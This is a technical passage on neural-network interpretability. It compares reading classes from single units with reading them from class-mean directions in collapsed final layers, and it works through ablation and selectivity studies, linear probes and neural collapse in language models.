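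Some evidence suggests that networks share axes closer to the classifier. *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks* (Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports that axes are consistent between individual brains, between networks with different architectures and training objectives, and between brains and networks. Related work by the same group, cited by Kapoor and colleagues, found such axes in the layer just before the classifier. Khosla and colleagues also report that the preferred axes need fewer active neurons than the alternatives, which fits the small feature lengths of non-negative codes with little overlap.

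Units that match well between networks need not be selective for a class. Two networks could each contain a unit that responds equally to cats and dogs, and those two units would count as a perfect match.

### Whether the preferred axes improve accuracy

If training favours particular axes, those axes may help the network with its task. In *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025) trained 180 networks on CIFAR10 with an extra loss term that compared the units in a chosen layer with those of a reference network. The term rewarded a match in half of the networks and penalised it in the other half. For every layer tested, the networks trained to match the reference were significantly more accurate, and the gap was larger in deeper layers.

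The researchers conclude that privileged axes help networks with nonlinear activation functions. However, the extra term affects more than the axes, because the matching score drops both when the features rotate and when the distances between them change. A network could lower its score by moving the features of different classes closer together, which would make it less accurate in any orientation. Comparing networks with the same geometry but different axes would avoid this problem. In the last layer, a linear classifier can adapt to any rotation, so orientation alone should not limit accuracy.

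*Contravariance Theory* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that when a task is hard and the network solving it is minimal, good performance is enough to force different networks to share axes at the level of single units. This might explain why brains and artificial networks have some units in common. The argument is less likely to apply to a last layer with 4,096 units for ten classes, which has far more units than it needs and many equally good ways to use them.

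## Reading a class from a unit and from a direction

An investigator can locate the signal for "cat" in a collapsed last layer by using the centred class mean for cats, scaled to length 1, as a direction, without needing a cat neuron. This direction works however the class means are oriented, but a single unit works only for some orientations, so it needs to be checked before anyone relies on it.

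### The class direction

Suppose the centred class means have length r and form a simplex ETF. If we subtract the global mean from the features and project them onto the class direction for cats, every cat has the value r and every other image has the value −r/(K−1). Any threshold between these values separates cats from all other images. NC2 fixes the inner products that determine both values, so rotating the layer does not change them.

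The gap between cats and the next class is widest along the cats' centred class mean. For any unit vector v, let c be the projection of that mean onto v. The centred class means sum to zero, so the projections of the other classes average −c/(K−1), and the highest of them is at least −c/(K−1). The gap is therefore at most cK/(K−1), and c reaches its maximum, r, only when v points along the cats' class mean.

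For ten classes and r = 1, the widest gap between the top class and the runner-up is 1.11. In the standard orientation, the gap at the cat unit is 1.05, so reading that unit is almost as good as reading the direction. In a randomly oriented layer of 512 units, the gap at a typical unit is only about 0.025.

Under NC3, the classifier's row for cats is proportional to the centred class mean, so the row gives a second way to find the same direction. The average row should be subtracted first, because adding the same vector to every row changes no prediction. Comparing the two directions also tests whether the network has reached NC3. If the cosine between them is well below 1, it has not, and the two directions have different meanings.

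Projecting onto the classifier's row for a class gives that class's score, apart from a constant. The K class scores are also units, and they are selective because training rewards the network for making the "cat" score highest on cats. Leavitt and Morcos therefore excluded the output layer from their analyses. A cat unit among the scores is not evidence of class-selective units in the layer before the output.

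### Checking a unit

Four steps can establish whether a single unit in that layer is a good substitute for the class direction:

1. If the features are non-negative, measure the cosines between the class means before centring. Even the largest should be close to zero.
2. Compute the selectivity of every unit on images from outside the training set, and look at the whole distribution instead of the best few units. Choose a measure that also works with negative values, such as the favourite class's lead in standard deviations.
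3. Compare these scores with those of randomly rotated axes. The original units should score clearly higher.
4. Delete the unit by fixing its activation at zero, and record the effect on each class. Do the same for random units and for the rotated axes.

Accuracy alone is a crude measure for the last step, since a deletion can lower a class's score a lot without changing any prediction. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses more sensitive measures: the correct class's score and probability, the confidence in the original prediction, the share of predictions that change, and the margin, which is the correct class's score minus the highest competing score.

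The effect of fixing a unit's activation also depends on the value chosen. In convolutional networks trained on CIFAR10, Morcos and colleagues found that fixing units at their average did more damage than fixing them at zero. One possible reason is that zero is an ordinary value for a ReLU unit, while the average may not be. For example, if a unit is at 10 for cats and at zero for the other nine classes, its average is 1, and fixing it there adds a weak cat signal to every image of a dog or truck.

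### How much of a class survives a deletion

The effect of a deletion is easiest to calculate for an orthogonal frame. Suppose a layer of 512 units has ten perpendicular class means of length 1, and the classifier's rows equal those means, with equal biases. A cat image then scores 1 for "cat" and 0 for every other class. Deleting units removes their terms from the inner products that give these scores, so the "cat" score falls to the share of the cat mean's squared length that lies on the remaining units.

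Suppose first that the frame is randomly oriented, which requires a layer that allows negative values. The share on q of the p units has mean q/p and variance

2q(p−q)/(p²(p+2))

If we delete half of the 512 units, each class keeps half of its squared length on average, with a standard deviation of 0.03. The scores for the wrong classes move about 0.02 away from zero. The margin therefore drops from 1 to about 0.47, but no prediction changes. Even with 32 units left, the network would misclassify fewer than one class in 10,000.

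With one unit per class, deleting the cat unit makes every cat image produce a vector of zeros and leaves the other nine classes unaffected. Deleting a random half of the layer erases each class with probability one half. The average share left is still 0.5, but its standard deviation is 0.5 instead of 0.03.

A layer can also have disjoint supports, with a separate group of units for each class. The table shows the share of the cats' squared length that remains after each of three kinds of deletion. In the second arrangement, each class has its own 51 equally active units, and two units are inactive.

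| Arrangement | Random half of the layer deleted | Strongest cat unit deleted | 51 strongest cat units deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unit per class | 0 or 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 51 units per class | 0.50 ± 0.07 | 0.98 | 0 |
| Random orientation | 0.50 ± 0.03 | 0.98 | 0.56 |

Deleting one unit has the same effect in the last two rows, although every active unit in the second arrangement is perfectly selective and none in the random orientation is. Deleting a random half of the layer hardly distinguishes them either. The difference appears only when we delete the strongest cat units together. With 51 units per class, this removes the entire cat signal and leaves the other classes unaffected. In the random orientation, cats keep more than half of their signal and the other classes lose about a tenth of theirs.

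In real collapsed layers, however, many units are silent for a given class. In the MNIST networks of Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto, an average of 26 percent of units are silent for a given digit, and deleting them would not change any score for that digit's training images.

Deleting the class direction has the same effect in all three arrangements. The deletion sets the projection onto that direction to its value at the global mean and leaves the rest of the features unchanged. The features of a cat image then move to the global mean, which is equally far from every class mean, so the network can no longer identify the class. With ten classes, images of the other nine keep at least 89 percent of their margin.

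### Experiments that delete or suppress selective units

The best-known experiments of this kind predate the term "neural collapse" and mostly examined layers further from the classifier. Morcos and colleagues deleted one unit at a time and compared the rise in test loss with the unit's selectivity index. The rank correlation was 0.095 in a fully connected network trained on MNIST and −0.428 in a convolutional network trained on CIFAR10. The negative correlation came mostly from early layers, and later layers showed no relationship.

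They concluded that a unit's selectivity is a poor guide to its importance. One possible reason, based on the arithmetic above, is that a perfectly selective unit matters very little on its own when it is one of 51.

They also deleted growing numbers of units in random order. Networks that had memorised random labels lost accuracy faster than networks trained on correct ones. Across 192 CIFAR10 models with varied training settings, robustness to these deletions correlated with test accuracy at 0.914. Networks that generalise well therefore seem to spread or duplicate their information, but a random orientation and equal groups of selective units would both produce this robustness.

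In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) looked at single classes instead of the total loss. They deleted a unit that responded to beds from an AlexNet trained to recognise 365 kinds of places. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6 to 50.4 percent, but accuracy dropped by 23 points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. Deleting a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. With 365 classes, even getting every image in one class wrong would reduce overall accuracy by less than 0.3 points, so a large drop in one class could easily go unnoticed in the overall figure.

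Deleting a single unit in the fifth convolutional layer lowered accuracy on some class by more than 10 points for over half of the units. Part of that could be chance, because each unit's figure is the largest of 365 changes, each measured on only 200 test images. To check, Zhou and colleagues deleted random directions in the same layer. Deleting units lowered accuracy on the worst-affected class more than deleting random directions did, which is good evidence that the unit axes matter in that layer.

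Removing a selective unit also tended to do more damage to the worst-affected class, even though it did less damage overall, so the results are compatible with those of Morcos and colleagues.

The same study deleted units in groups, each time choosing the unit whose loss hurt a given class most. Deleting five units lowered performance on the class by about 28 points on average, and deleting ten lowered it by more than 40, while deleting the same number of random units had almost no effect. So these classes depended on small groups of units. Training the layer with dropout made single deletions much less damaging, as we would expect if dropout spreads each class over more units.

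Leavitt and Morcos pointed out that deleting units from a finished network cannot show whether the network needed selective units in the first place. They therefore added the average selectivity index to the training loss to raise or lower selectivity during training. In ResNet18 on Tiny ImageNet, lowering the average index from 0.35 to 0.22 raised test accuracy from 51.6 to 53.6 percent. At an index of 0.12, accuracy was about the same as without the added term. In a smaller ResNet on CIFAR10, cutting selectivity by a factor of about 20 lowered accuracy by 2 points.

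A network could satisfy such a penalty by rotating its selectivity off the unit axes. To test this, the researchers searched each layer for the most selective direction. In all but the last two convolutional layers, that direction also became less selective as the penalty grew, so the penalty did more than rotate the features. In the last two, its selectivity stayed about the same at every penalty strength. This fits the rotation argument, since the classifier needs directions that separate the classes but does not need them to line up with units.

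Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy, to about 25 percent under the strongest reward. This seems to conflict with experiments such as CCAR, which aligned classes with units with little or no loss of accuracy. But the reward does not assign units to classes, so a layer in which every unit responds only to cats would get the highest possible score. This may explain part of the drop in accuracy.

Later studies have mixed results. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that deleting class-selective units does more damage in the first epochs than later, so networks may come to depend less on these units. *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) found that deleting class-specific neurons in a general-purpose audio model had a clearer effect on the targeted classes than deleting random ones. It also found that deleting 26 neurons shared by classical music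 and jazz improved accuracy on country and pop.

*Interpreting Speckle Effects Through Neuron Interventions* (2026) examined neurons that respond to speckle, a grainy image noise. Restoring the activations of the 36 selective neurons did not improve the network's reconstruction of the image. This is another case in which selectivity did not predict the result of an intervention, although it concerns noise rather than classes.

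### Directions that do not affect the output

Directions that separate classes can be too easy to find. A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on recorded activations. With 512 units and a bias, a probe can fit any yes-or-no labelling of 513 images, provided their activation vectors are affinely independent. Testing on new images exposes such accidental fits, but a probe that passes may still have found information that has no effect on the network's output.

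Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, merged the ten classes of CIFAR10 into five pairs, such as aeroplanes with dogs, and trained ResNet18 on the five labels until its features collapsed into five clusters. They then used an unsupervised method to split each cluster in two and trained a probe on the resulting ten groups. Although the network had no output that could distinguish an aeroplane from a dog, the probe sorted more than 93 percent of test images into the original ten classes, about as many as a ResNet18 trained on all ten labels.

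At the last layer, we can calculate exactly which directions affect the output. Moving the features a distance t along a direction v changes the score of class k by t(w_k · v). If v is perpendicular to every difference between two rows of W, all the scores change equally and the prediction stays the same. With 512 units and five classes, such directions form a subspace of at least 508 dimensions, where a probe may find information that the classifier does not use.

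The class direction avoids this problem. Moving the features along the classifier's row for cats always raises the "cat" score, and under NC3 the centred class mean points the same way. No probe is needed, because the direction comes from either an average or the network's weights.

Leavitt and Morcos found that the most selective direction in a layer was consistently more selective than the units, and they note that this is expected from a search over all directions. A very selective direction is therefore not evidence that the units are unselective.

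In earlier layers, class directions are harder to read from the weights, because the next weight matrix has no row for a class such as cats and a nonlinear function usually follows it. In *Feature learning in deep classifiers through Intermediate Neural Collapse* (2023), Rangamani, Lindegaard and colleagues looked for collapse in the intermediate layers of fully connected, convolutional and residual networks. They found that, beyond a certain depth, variation within classes made up less than about a fifth of the total. The class means also moved towards a simplex ETF, most clearly in the deepest layers.

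However, their version of NC3 for these layers compares the whole space spanned by the centred class means with the whole space spanned by the K input directions to which the next weight matrix responds most strongly. The two spaces were well aligned in the collapsed layers, though less so inside residual blocks.

This alignment is good evidence that the next layer uses the space containing the class means. But the alignment would be just as good if the class means were rotated within that space, so it cannot show that a particular weight is linked to cats. To find out whether the cat direction matters in an earlier layer, an investigator has to change the features along that direction and measure the effect on the output.

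### Test images and subclasses

Researchers usually measure collapse on training images, but people interpreting a network often care about new ones. Yang and colleagues cite two studies that disagree about whether collapse extends beyond the training set. Hui and colleagues (2022) concluded that it does not, while Galanti and colleagues (2021) found that it extends to test images and to new classes. Both units and directions therefore need testing on new images, where a gap between classes that was clear in training may shrink relative to the scatter within each class.

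The small scatter that remains within a class can also have structure. Yang and colleagues found that the aeroplanes and dogs in the merged classes still formed separate clusters after 1,000 epochs in ResNet and DenseNet networks, but not in VGG.

Whether subclasses stay separate also depends on how similar they are. In a ResNet18 trained with the 20 official groups of CIFAR100 classes as labels, the features of bicycles and motorcycles mixed together, but both stayed separate from buses, pickup trucks and trains. A unit or direction could therefore respond to a subclass that has no label. A selectivity measure based on the training labels would miss this, because it averages over each class.

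### Language models and modular addition

A language model is also a classifier, with one class for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. The language models in *Linguistic Collapse* had 29,233 token classes and between 64 and 1,024 units. A simplex ETF can have at most one more class than there are units, so even the widest model could fit one for at most 1,025 classes. The classes can't have disjoint supports either, because even the widest layer has about 29 tokens for every unit.

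Directions have to overlap as well. For K vectors of length 1 in p dimensions, the average squared cosine over all pairs is at least (K−p)/(p(K−1)). For the token classes, the typical cosine is therefore at least 0.03 with 1,024 units and 0.12 with 64, so a projection onto one token's direction picks up a little of the signal for thousands of others.

Larger models and longer training brought some of the collapse measures closer to their limits. Variation within classes fell, and the class means spread out more evenly. But the class means did not align with the classifier's rows, so in these models the two ways of finding a class direction give different directions. An interpreter needs the classifier's row to find how a change in the features affects a token's score, and the class mean to find where the features for that token tend to lie.

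Networks can also depart from a simplex ETF even when they have enough units to form one. *Beyond Neural Collapse* trained networks to add two numbers modulo 97, a task with 97 possible answers. The classifier's rows settled on a circle in two dimensions instead of spreading over 96.

If the centred class means line up with the rows, as the paper's theory assumes, neighbouring classes on the circle are 3.7 degrees apart. When the class means have length 1, the projection onto a class direction is 1 for the class itself and 0.998 for its neighbours. The correct class still has the highest score, but even a little noise would make a threshold on this one projection unreliable.

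No single unit in such a layer can respond to one answer alone either, however the layer is rotated. In every orientation, a unit's class responses are the projections of points on a circle onto one axis, so they follow a cosine wave around the circle.
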